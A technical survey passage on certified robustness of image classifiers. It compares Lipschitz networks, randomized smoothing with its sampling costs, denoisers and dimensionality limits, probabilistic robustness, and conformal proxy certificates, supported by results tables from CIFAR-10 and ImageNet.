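Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that suitable Lipschitz networks might certify ℓ∞ robustness better than relaxations do. Certified training has since overtaken SortNet, one such network, at the small radii, but not at 8/255. An ℓ∞-distance network also reached 40.06% certified accuracy at 8/255, so the advantage isn't unique to SortNet. The advantage comes from a smaller training gap. SortNet scores 41.50% under a 100-step PGD attack, which is about the same as De Palma's adversarially trained teacher under AutoAttack and 5 points above CC-Dist.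 SortNet's verification gap is only about one point.

### Could certified networks catch up by growing?

The network that Wu and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes, described in the first section, scores 86.06% under attack at a radius of 0.5. It should do at least as well at the three smaller radii used for Lipschitz networks. The largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is therefore at least 4 points behind at 36/255, 17 at 72/255 and 30 at 108/255. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters added 2.5 points at the smallest radius but less than one at each of the others. Further scaling might nearly close the gap at the smallest radius, but it would barely narrow the gaps at larger radii.

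Tighter certificates could help more at larger radii. The formula m/√2 assumes that the margin falls at the fastest possible rate until it reaches the decision boundary, which is often too pessimistic. BRONet-M, a smaller version of BRONet, has a verification gap of 6.2 points at 36/255, 14.4 at 72/255 and 22.2 at 108/255. At the largest of these radii, its accuracy is 62.6% under AutoAttack and 40.4% certified. A slower verifier might prove some of the images in this gap safe without changing the network, but certification would then take more than a single pass.

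Empirical models face diminishing returns too. Brau and colleagues report that the RobustBench leader at ℓ∞ 8/255 took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Its designers' scaling law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, after about 10³⁰ operations. But certified networks start more than 30 points below that leader at this radius. Their best result is 41.78%, from SortNet trained with generated data, and LipNeXt was scaled up under the ℓ2 norm instead. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged SortNet, training took roughly four times as much computation, and certified accuracy on ImageNet64 rose from 9.02% to 9.54%.

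## How far can randomized smoothing close the gap?

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an image without examining the network's layers, so it can certify large pretrained models that bound-based verifiers cannot handle. It has produced the highest certified ℓ2 accuracies on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, it is still 29 points behind the best empirical defence at a radius of 0.5, and it certifies very few images against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

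### The certificate and why it is tight

Let f be the network inside the smoothed classifier, and let p be a lower confidence bound on the probability that f assigns a copy with noise level σ to the winning class. The other classes have a combined probability of at most 1 − p, so the formula in the first section reduces to

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, a bound of p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives 1.16. If p is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate.

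Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this formula by looking for the worst possible f. Suppose there are two classes, frog and truck, and an attacker moves the image by δ. The noise is now centred on x + δ. Among all the classifiers that give "frog" a share of p at x, the worst is the one that loses the most frog votes in the move. It assigns "truck" to the points whose probability density grows by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, its share of frog votes is

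Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Because f could be this flat-boundary classifier, no method that uses only p can certify a larger radius. The certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary if f is linear, but it may be smaller than that distance for any other network.

Certified accuracy can fall short of accuracy under attack for four reasons. A finite sample limits how high a lower bound we can prove on p, the probability that the network predicts the top class under noise. The formula for the certified radius uses nothing about the network except p. The noise makes images harder to classify. Attacks on smoothed classifiers may also be too weak, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

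### What sampling costs

Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability, with a failure probability of α = 0.001. Even if all n copies agree, this lower bound can be no higher than α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. The limit is 1.6 with 10,000 copies and would rise only to 2.2 with a million.

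Sampling error matters little well below this ceiling. If the true share is 90%, it shrinks the radius by about 4% with 10,000 copies and about 1% with 100,000.

Hu and colleagues, who built the Lipschitz network LipNeXt, object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the application, but the claim about samples is overstated. Cutting the rate, α, from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many samples to keep the same ceiling on the certified radius. Without extra samples, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 1.91 to 1.82.

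The time needed to certify each image is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months, so they certified only 500. Their ImageNet results are therefore uncertain by roughly four percentage points either way. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of an image, although the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

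Better statistics can certify a larger radius from the same sample. The formula r = σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes that all remaining votes go to a single rival. If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, this formula certifies nothing, but the two-class formula from the first section gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5. The two-class formula requires an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and since the runner-up can't be identified with certainty from the sample, the usual procedure bounds every class. On ImageNet, this means dividing α among 1,000 classes, which widens each interval.

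Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, group the classes instead. They use a small first sample to pick out the leading classes and put all the others into one bucket, whose combined share is an upper limit on the share of each class in it. If the bucket gets more votes than the runner-up, the method takes classes out of it and treats them separately. It typically ends with three to five groups, so each interval gets a fifth or more of α instead of a thousandth. On ImageNet, the grouped intervals worked well across the whole range of radii, while each older procedure worked well over only part of it. The paper also corrects an error in some earlier work, which divided α between only two classes even though the same sample determined which class was the runner-up.

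*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) bounds the difference between the top two classes directly. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by a relative 0.3% to 5.5% at radii up to 2.5, but the advantage shrank as the sample grew. Tighter intervals therefore mainly reduce the number of samples needed.

Other proposals avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates the effect of the noise analytically, which makes certification almost ten times faster. The method relies on this approximation, whereas standard smoothing makes no assumption about the network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take little compute, but their guarantee holds on average over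 inputs rather than for each input.

### Using more than the vote share

Since the formula is the best possible given p alone, certifying a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier requires more information about the network, such as its votes at a second noise level. Suppose "frog" gets 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5. The worst-case classifier has its boundary at a distance of 0.64, so at σ = 0.25 it would give "frog" 99.5%. If the real network gives "frog" 99.99% at the lower noise level, it cannot be the worst-case classifier, and the certified radius can grow. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses certificates that combine several noise distributions in this way. The extra votes are used only to certify the image, so the classifier and its accuracy stay the same.

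Delattre and colleagues use the network's Lipschitz constant instead. The worst-case classifier jumps from one class to the other at its boundary, but class probabilities with a Lipschitz constant of L can only go from 0 to 1 over a distance of at least 1/L. The smoothed classifier must average these probabilities rather than count votes, because votes would still jump at the boundary.

Ordinary smoothing ensures that Φ⁻¹ of the top class's smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which is 8.3 when σ = 0.12. If the base classifier has Lipschitz constant L = 4, the theorem of Delattre and colleagues lowers this bound to about 7.0 where the smoothed probability is close to one half, so the certified radius there is about 18% larger. The benefit fades as the probability approaches 1, where the standard certificates are largest.

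On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz-based curve came closer to accuracy under a PGD attack than the standard certificate did. The curve isn't a guarantee, though, because Delattre and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constants by gradient ascent, which can miss the true maximum. For a 110-layer residual network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, they estimated a local constant of 19. The provable bound, which is the product of the layers' constants, was almost 10 billion, too large to improve on the standard certificate.

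LiResNet, the Lipschitz network from the previous section, is more promising. After training with the same noise, its estimated Lipschitz constant was 4.8 and its provable bound was 6. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the theorem would give valid certificates with radii up to about 8% larger. This modest gain would require giving up smoothing's ability to work with any network.

### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

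Noise lowers accuracy even when no certificate is required. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unmodified images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. They had trained the networks on noisy images, because networks trained only on clean images classify noisy ones badly. Their best certified accuracies were 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, each at a different noise level.

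Denoised smoothing removes the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because it applies to any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. If the denoiser adds misleading details, p falls and the radius shrinks, but the guarantee still holds.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, so they can already denoise images at every noise level. The method rescales each noisy copy, picks the step whose noise level matches σ and predicts the clean image in a single pass. Using pretrained models without further training, it certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best result and 30 points above earlier denoised smoothing.

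Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran this approach in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* with 10,000 noisy copies, using a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. At σ = 0.5, it certified 52.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 74.4%. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Even the much smaller network of Cohen and colleagues certified 37%. Smoothing has this advantage over LipNeXt because it can use an ordinary network, but it requires thousands of passes per image.

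Later work has adapted the denoiser to the task. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a text-to-image model as the denoiser and to generate a few reference images. The method improved the certified robustness of CLIP, a model that can classify images into categories described in words, without using any of the original training data.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the rerun of Carlini and colleagues' method has 86.61% clean accuracy and 57.02% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The best empirical defence from the first section scores 86.06% under attack at the same radius. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at this noise level requires p of at least 97.7%. With 10,000 copies, the observed share must be about 98.2%, so unlimited sampling would add only the images whose p lies between those two figures. Most of the 29-point shortfall must therefore come from classification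 errors on noisy copies and from the worst-case assumption behind the formula.

### Adapting the noise to the image

Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise, while others are classified correctly only at a low σ, so any single σ is a compromise. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.8 at σ = 0.25. Raising σ to 1 allows radii up to 3.2 but greatly reduces clean accuracy.

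Choosing the best σ for each image separately doesn't by itself give a valid certificate, because a small change to the image might alter the chosen σ. The prediction would then come from a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover. Some earlier methods solved this by storing a region around each test image and using one σ throughout it, but this made their predictions depend on which images had come before. Another approach limited how much σ could vary, which left little room to adapt it to each image.

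Sun and colleagues certify the choice of σ as well as the class. A first smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and smoothing provides a radius R₁ within which this choice cannot change. A second classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, predicts the class and has its own radius R₂. Within the smaller of the two radii, σ is constant, so the ordinary certificate applies. If the two steps have failure probabilities α and β, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α − β, even if their errors are correlated. Sun and colleagues formalised the proofs in the proof language Lean.

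To train the first classifier, they measured the radius that each σ gave on each training image, using only 100 noisy copies. They then trained it to choose a σ that gave a larger radius, with little penalty for one almost as good as the best. Another loss term penalized inconsistent choices across noisy copies, because an unstable choice makes R₁ small.

The tables compare the method to fixed noise and to Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method that tries the largest σ first. Both adaptive methods include fine-tuning, while the fixed-noise rows use the pretrained models unchanged. All the results use 10,000 copies per smoothed classifier and an overall α of 0.001.

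| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 4.89% |
| Multiscale | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 5.31% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 6.65% |

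| ImageNet | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at most radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5, even without fine-tuning, beats dual smoothing on ImageNet at every radius up to 1.5, and on CIFAR-10 at every radius up to 1.25 in the table. The main benefit of adaptation so far is that one classifier can certify some images at large radii without the low clean accuracy of σ = 1. Adaptation hasn't reduced the gap at the radii where smoothing is strongest. Dual smoothing took an average of 22.58 seconds to certify each image, compared with 20.21 for Multiscale and 14.07 for fixed noise.

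A similar problem arises if a designer discards implausible noisy copies and takes the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) proves that the resulting vote share certifies nothing by itself, because for any share below 100% there is a filter that puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the image. The attacker's change to the image can also affect which copies pass the filter, as well as how they are classified.

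The fix is to count votes as shares of all the copies, including the discarded ones. For example, if the filter drops half the copies and 90% of the rest vote "frog", the usable shares are 45% for "frog" and at most 5% for any rival. With σ = 0.5, these shares give a valid radius of 0.38, whereas treating the 90% as p would wrongly give 0.64.

### Are attacks on smoothed classifiers strong enough?

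Attacking a smoothed classifier is harder than attacking the network inside it because the attacker has to change the outcome of the whole vote and average each gradient step over many noise samples. With too few samples, the gradient is unreliable and the attack may miss changes that would work. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't attack the smoothed classifier directly and that their empirical accuracy is probably slightly too high as a result. Part of the verification gap in their experiment may therefore be vulnerability that their attack failed to find.

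The definition of a successful attack is also less clear. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, point out that when a defence draws new noise for each prediction, no input is certain to fool it. The same altered image may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, particularly if the defender uses few noisy copies. An attacker can also aim for a near tie between classes. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can make the classifier abstain often, even though the certificate correctly rules out a different winning class.

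*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that networks trained on Gaussian noise for smoothing are much less robust to attacks than adversarially trained ones. However, adversarially trained networks handle Gaussian noise too poorly for smoothing to certify them directly. The paper proposes adapting these networks at prediction time, without retraining them, so that smoothing can certify them.

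### Why large images need so much noise

An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of ε√d to cover ℓ∞ changes of up to ε, where d is the number of input values (see the conversion in the first section). A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), so the radius must be 12.2 to cover ε = 8/255. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, σ must be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

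Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise distribution has much the same problem as Gaussian noise if its certificate must hold for every f. The noise must make x and every allowed x + v hard to tell apart, because otherwise some f could distinguish them, and smoothing it would give different answers at the two points. At least d/2 of the corner directions of the ℓ∞ ball are at right angles to one another, and the noise must spread over a distance of about ε√d in each of them. The variance must therefore grow in proportion to d for 99% of pixels. This means that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d gives almost the best ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

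In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for noise that is independent in each pixel. Greg Yang and colleagues proved a related limit the same year for certificates that use only vote shares. Other noise shapes do help in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all the input values. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1, a comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists certified accuracy of 59.4% with uniform noise and 38.8% with Laplace noise.

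More pixels can also make an image easier to recognise under noise. If a classifier averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, the noise in the averages has half the original standard deviation. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the ℓ2 radius. Since √d doubles too, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. When Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels across and doubled σ, the curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius looked similar at both sizes.

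For images with this kind of redundancy, a larger size need not make ℓ∞ certification worse, but it does not improve on a small version of the same image. The small-image results are already poor at large radii. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best result in the table at 1.75 is 8.83%, compared with 40.39% for the ℓ∞ network SortNet at 8/255.

At 2/255, smoothing remains competitive. Blum and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images, about 2.5 points below the best certified training result, with 78.8% clean accuracy. Because they used σ = 0.12, almost every noisy copy of an image must be classified correctly. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, certification fails if more than three are misclassified.

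The theorems' constants are loose. For an ImageNet-sized image at 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points in the vote, the bound of Blum and colleagues requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while Gaussian noise would need about 18. The theorem does not rule out a noise distribution that needs a standard deviation between these values, though its proof shows that the required noise must grow with d. Blum and colleagues ask whether the bound can be improved.

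The theorems also assume that the certificate must hold for every f. This assumption does not apply to certificates that use the network's Lipschitz constant or votes at several noise levels, but none of these has yet provided large ℓ∞ radii.

Blum and colleagues suggested another solution, which is to reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects each image onto a smaller set of directions that account for most of the variation in the data, then smooths in that space. An attacker gains nothing by changing the image in the discarded directions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths lower-dimensional parts of the image separately.

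The second of these works is motivated by an upper bound on ℓ2 radii that multiplies 5/√d by the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise that length is about σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and the bound is about 5σ at any image size. ℓ2 radii are therefore limited by how much noise the classifier can tolerate rather than by image dimension, and better denoisers can still raise that limit.

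## What is gained by guaranteeing less than worst-case safety for every input?

Randomized smoothing relaxes the worst-case guarantee slightly, because its certificates hold only with high probability. Other proposals relax it much further to improve accuracy, reduce computation or cover larger models. How much protection remains depends on what the probability in the guarantee ranges over.

| Source of randomness | What the guarantee limits | Attackers it still covers |
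|---|---|---|
| The certifier's own sampling | The chance of a false certificate for this input | Anyone who stays within the ball and cannot predict the sampled noise |
| The perturbation | The share of the ball where the model errs | None who search for errors, only random noise |
| Future inputs | The share of inputs for which the guarantee fails | At best, anyone who stays within the ball but does not choose the clean inputs |

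*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that the term "probabilistic robustness" is often ambiguous about which variable is random. It also points out that even deterministic certification is probabilistic for a new input, because nobody knows in advance whether the input will be certified. A certified accuracy of 65% estimates the chance that it will be. But if a deterministic certifier then checks the input and issues a certificate, that certificate has no exceptions.

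### Safety against most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input x with label y as robust if

P[f(x + δ) = y] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where δ is a random perturbation, for example a uniform one from the ball, and ρ is a small tolerance. With ρ = 0.001, the classifier f may err on one thousandth of the ball's volume.

In high dimensions, the thousandth of perturbations that cause errors can lie very close to the image. Suppose a flat decision boundary separates that thousandth from the rest of an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Along any fixed direction, the position of a random point in the ball has a standard deviation of only about 0.018ε. A boundary that a random point crosses once in a thousand tries is 3.09 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.056ε. An attacker who follows the gradient can cross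 it in one step, using less than 6% of the allowed change. Random guessing has a 95% chance of finding at least one error in 3,000 tries.

The same geometry explains why this kind of robustness reduces accuracy so little. For two classes with Gaussian data, Robey and colleagues proved that the best linear classifier acts as if each class's centre had moved towards the other by a distance v. For worst-case robustness, v is the full radius ε. For a tolerance ρ, v is the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap containing a share ρ of the volume, which is 0.056ε in the example. For any fixed ρ above zero, v approaches zero as the dimension d grows, so the loss of accuracy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, but for ρ = 0 the loss doesn't vanish.

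Their training method, PRL, samples random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the fraction ρ of them with the highest loss. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
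| PRL | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

For at least 87% of the test images, the PRL network resists nearly all random perturbations but fails against an attack. The random-perturbation figures are estimates from 100 draws per image, too few for a proof. Proving that the network misclassifies at most 1% of an image's random perturbations, with at most a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong, takes 688 draws, all classified correctly. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% takes 6,905. The number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network, so the guarantee is available for models that no verifier can handle.

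*PROVEN* (2018) derives probabilistic certificates from worst-case bounds such as CROWN's, with almost no extra computation. It reports that accepting even a small statistical risk allows much larger certified radii. This is possible because random noise rarely lowers a bound nearly as far as the worst perturbation does. For a linear bound with 3,072 coefficients of equal size, uniform random noise in the same ℓ∞ ball causes more than about 1/31 of the worst-case drop only once in a thousand draws.

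PRL's advantage on random perturbations comes from its higher clean accuracy. Of the images it classifies correctly, 94% also pass the 99% test, compared with 98% for the adversarially trained network. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to random perturbations with little or no extra effort. Training for random perturbations preserved more clean accuracy and generalised better to new data, but it didn't provide comparable resistance to attacks.

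Probabilistic robustness suits failures that no attacker causes, such as those from sensor noise. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, discusses how measured failure rates can feed into a safety case for a whole system. These rates depend on the assumed noise distribution, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where that distribution is unknown. Allowing every possible distribution would bring back worst-case robustness, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single adversarial example. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still defines robustness probabilistically, as the probability that a random perturbation fails to fool the classifier.

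### Extending local checks to unseen inputs

Probably approximately global robustness replaces random perturbations with random inputs. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, record two numbers for each sampled image: the network's confidence in its prediction, and the distance to the nearest adversarial example according to an attack or a verifier, which they call the oracle. An image is a counterexample to the pair (r, κ) if the confidence is at least κ but the distance is less than r. If a large enough sample contains no counterexample, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

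P(distance < r | confidence ≥ κ) < η/p_min.

Here η is the probability above which the sample must detect a set of counterexamples, and p_min is the smallest share of inputs that must reach confidence κ.

The result holds for all eligible pairs at once. On a plot of distance against confidence, every set of counterexamples is a simple corner-shaped region, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, classes or weights. With η = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the method needs 989,534 images to limit the failure rate to 1%. With η = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, it needs 31,635 to limit the rate to 5%.

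The attacks the guarantee covers depend on the oracle. Blohm and colleagues used PGD for the larger sample, on networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, so that result covers only attacks no stronger than the PGD attack they ran. For the smaller sample they used auto_LiRPA, a bound-based verifier that covers every attack within the ball, but only on MNIST networks with up to 1.7 million parameters.

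The theorem also requires independent samples from the real data distribution. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so Blohm and colleagues created more by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. Their estimates on separate test images agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs, or 92%. They attribute most of the failures to particular validation splits whose noisy copies may not have matched the real data.

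A small mismatch between the two distributions can raise the limit substantially. If their total variation distance is Λ, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than Λ, the limit becomes (η + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). In the setting with 989,534 images, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%. The guarantee also refers to confidence on the clean input, which a deployed system may never see. An attacker could start with a low-confidence image and raise the network's confidence in a wrong answer.

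*PROSAC* (2024) uses a statistical test to make a different claim about the population. It calls a model (α, ζ)-safe if the model passes a test for an error rate under attack below α, and the test has a probability of less than ζ of passing a model wrongly. The method works for large vision transformers, but it too covers only a stated attack.

### How proxy certificates work

Proxy certificates also average over future inputs, but they cover an attacker who finds the worst change within the ball. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski propose them in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* as a way to avoid the thousands of passes that smoothing needs for each input. A cheap test, the proxy, decides whether to trust a prediction. A false approval occurs when an attacker changes a clean input x to x′, the prediction changes, and the proxy approves x′ anyway. The method guarantees that

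E[max 1{f(x′) ≠ f(x)} × P(proxy approves x′)] ≤ α,

where the maximum is over all x′ in the perturbation set, 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise, and f is the majority vote over 50 noisy copies. The expectation averages over clean inputs and calibration sets.

In the experiments, the proxy adds noise to the received image once, passes it through the network and approves the prediction if that class's score exceeds a threshold λ. A higher λ means fewer approvals. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), sets the threshold. It requires a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ increases. After measuring the loss on n calibration inputs, it chooses the smallest λ for which

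(1 + total calibration loss)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next input is then at most α. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on that input. The data must be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely, so the new input is no more likely than the others to be a bad case. With 500 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the rule allows 24 errors.

Attacked inputs break exchangeability because the calibration images are clean. Zargarbashi and colleagues solve this in four steps:

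1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each clean calibration image at radius r.
2. Give every certified image a loss of 0, since no attack within the ball can change its prediction.
3. Give every other image a loss of 1 if the proxy approves a noisy copy of it. This treats all uncertified images as vulnerable.
4. Choose λ by conformal risk control, using a stricter limit than α.

None of these steps needs labelled images. The stricter limit accounts for the attacker's influence on the proxy. The proxy's approval of noisy copies is itself a smoothed yes-or-no decision. If it approves noisy copies of a clean image with probability p, then by the argument behind smoothing, the approval probability anywhere within ℓ2 distance r is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

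This function of p is concave, so its average over many images is at most its value at the average p. It is therefore enough to keep the average loss on clean images below

α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this limit, α_r, is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.41% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Because of the extra 1 in the calibration rule, n must be at least 1/α_r − 1, which is 244 images at radius 0.5 and about 1,200 at 0.75. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500 images, and the basic proxy rejected every input at radius 0.75.

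A version with heavier calibration uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to bound that image's approval probability separately. The extra computation happens only once, before deployment. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, this version raised the share of approved inputs at radius 0.38 from 47.6% to 56.0%, and approved 38.9% at radius 0.75. Smoothing itself certified 73.4% and 59.8% at the same radii.

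### The ImageNet result at radius 0.14

The main comparison uses a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. The first column counts all certified or approved inputs, and the second counts only those the network also classifies correctly.

| Method | Certified or approved | Also classified correctly | Passes for certification | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
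| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy with smoothing as a fallback | 72.35% | – | 779 | 829 |

Certifying with the proxy takes one pass, but choosing the label still takes 50, so the whole process takes 39 times less computation than smoothing, not 1,950 times less. Another version needs one pass in total because it takes both the label and the approval from a single noisy copy. Its guarantee applies to that random prediction instead of the majority vote.

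The fallback runs smoothing only when the proxy rejects an input. Both steps assess the same classifier, so this differs from routing inputs between two models. The fallback approves 2.29 percentage points more images than smoothing alone. These are the images that the proxy approved and smoothing could not certify. Some may be robust, but this is unproven. The higher coverage comes from using part of the 5% allowance for false approvals.

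The average of 779 passes reported for the fallback also seems slightly too low. If the proxy approves 56.11% of inputs, the remaining 43.89% need 1,950 more passes each, which brings the average to about 857 per input. The reported figure corresponds to a rejection rate of 39.9%, which appears in a separate table on compute. With either figure, the fallback cuts the number of passes needed for certification by more than half at this radius. At radius 0.5, the proxy rejects 75% of inputs and the saving falls to about a quarter.

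LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at almost the same radius. The proxy's 48.53% is higher, and would still be about 46% without the approved images that smoothing could not certify. But LipNeXt produces both the label and the certificate in one pass, and its certificates hold for each input.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10. The false-approval rate was 0.69% at radius 0.12 and 0.26% at 0.25, far below the permitted 5%. The calibration is cautious because it counts every uncertified image as vulnerable and assumes the worst possible effect on the proxy. The attack may also have missed some vulnerable images.

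### What an average guarantee leaves open

The attacker may choose any change within the ball but not the population of clean inputs. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who uploads only fragile photographs, or photographs from a class on which the proxy does badly. It also doesn't cover someone who keeps resubmitting the same image, because the proxy draws fresh noise each time. If the proxy approves a vulnerable image with probability 3%, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds with probability 78%. For a smoothing certificate with a failure probability of 0.1%, 50 attempts give at most a 5% chance of a false certificate.

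An attacker can also choose which inputs in the normal stream to alter. Among 10,000 inputs, the guarantee allows an average of up to 500 false approvals. An attacker who can identify the vulnerable inputs and alters only those might succeed often, even if the overall false approval rate stays below 5%.

Ordinary changes in the data can break exchangeability too. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the underlying method to non-exchangeable data, while Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent inputs. But those inputs must be clean, and an operator under attack may not know which ones are.

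The 5% limit applies to the error rate averaged over calibration sets as well as inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10 at radius 0 with 500 calibration images, the error rate averaged 5.00% across random calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points. Roughly half of the sets therefore exceeded the limit, usually slightly. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.45 points.

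The guarantee does not apply to each subgroup separately. At radius 0.12, four of the ten classes exceeded the 2.97% limit on clean CIFAR-10 images, with trucks the highest at 3.46%. A user who sees an approval may care more about the share of approvals that smoothing could not support, which was 6% overall but about 12% for cats and deer because the proxy approved few images of either. Separate thresholds for each class could reduce the imbalance but would require more calibration data.

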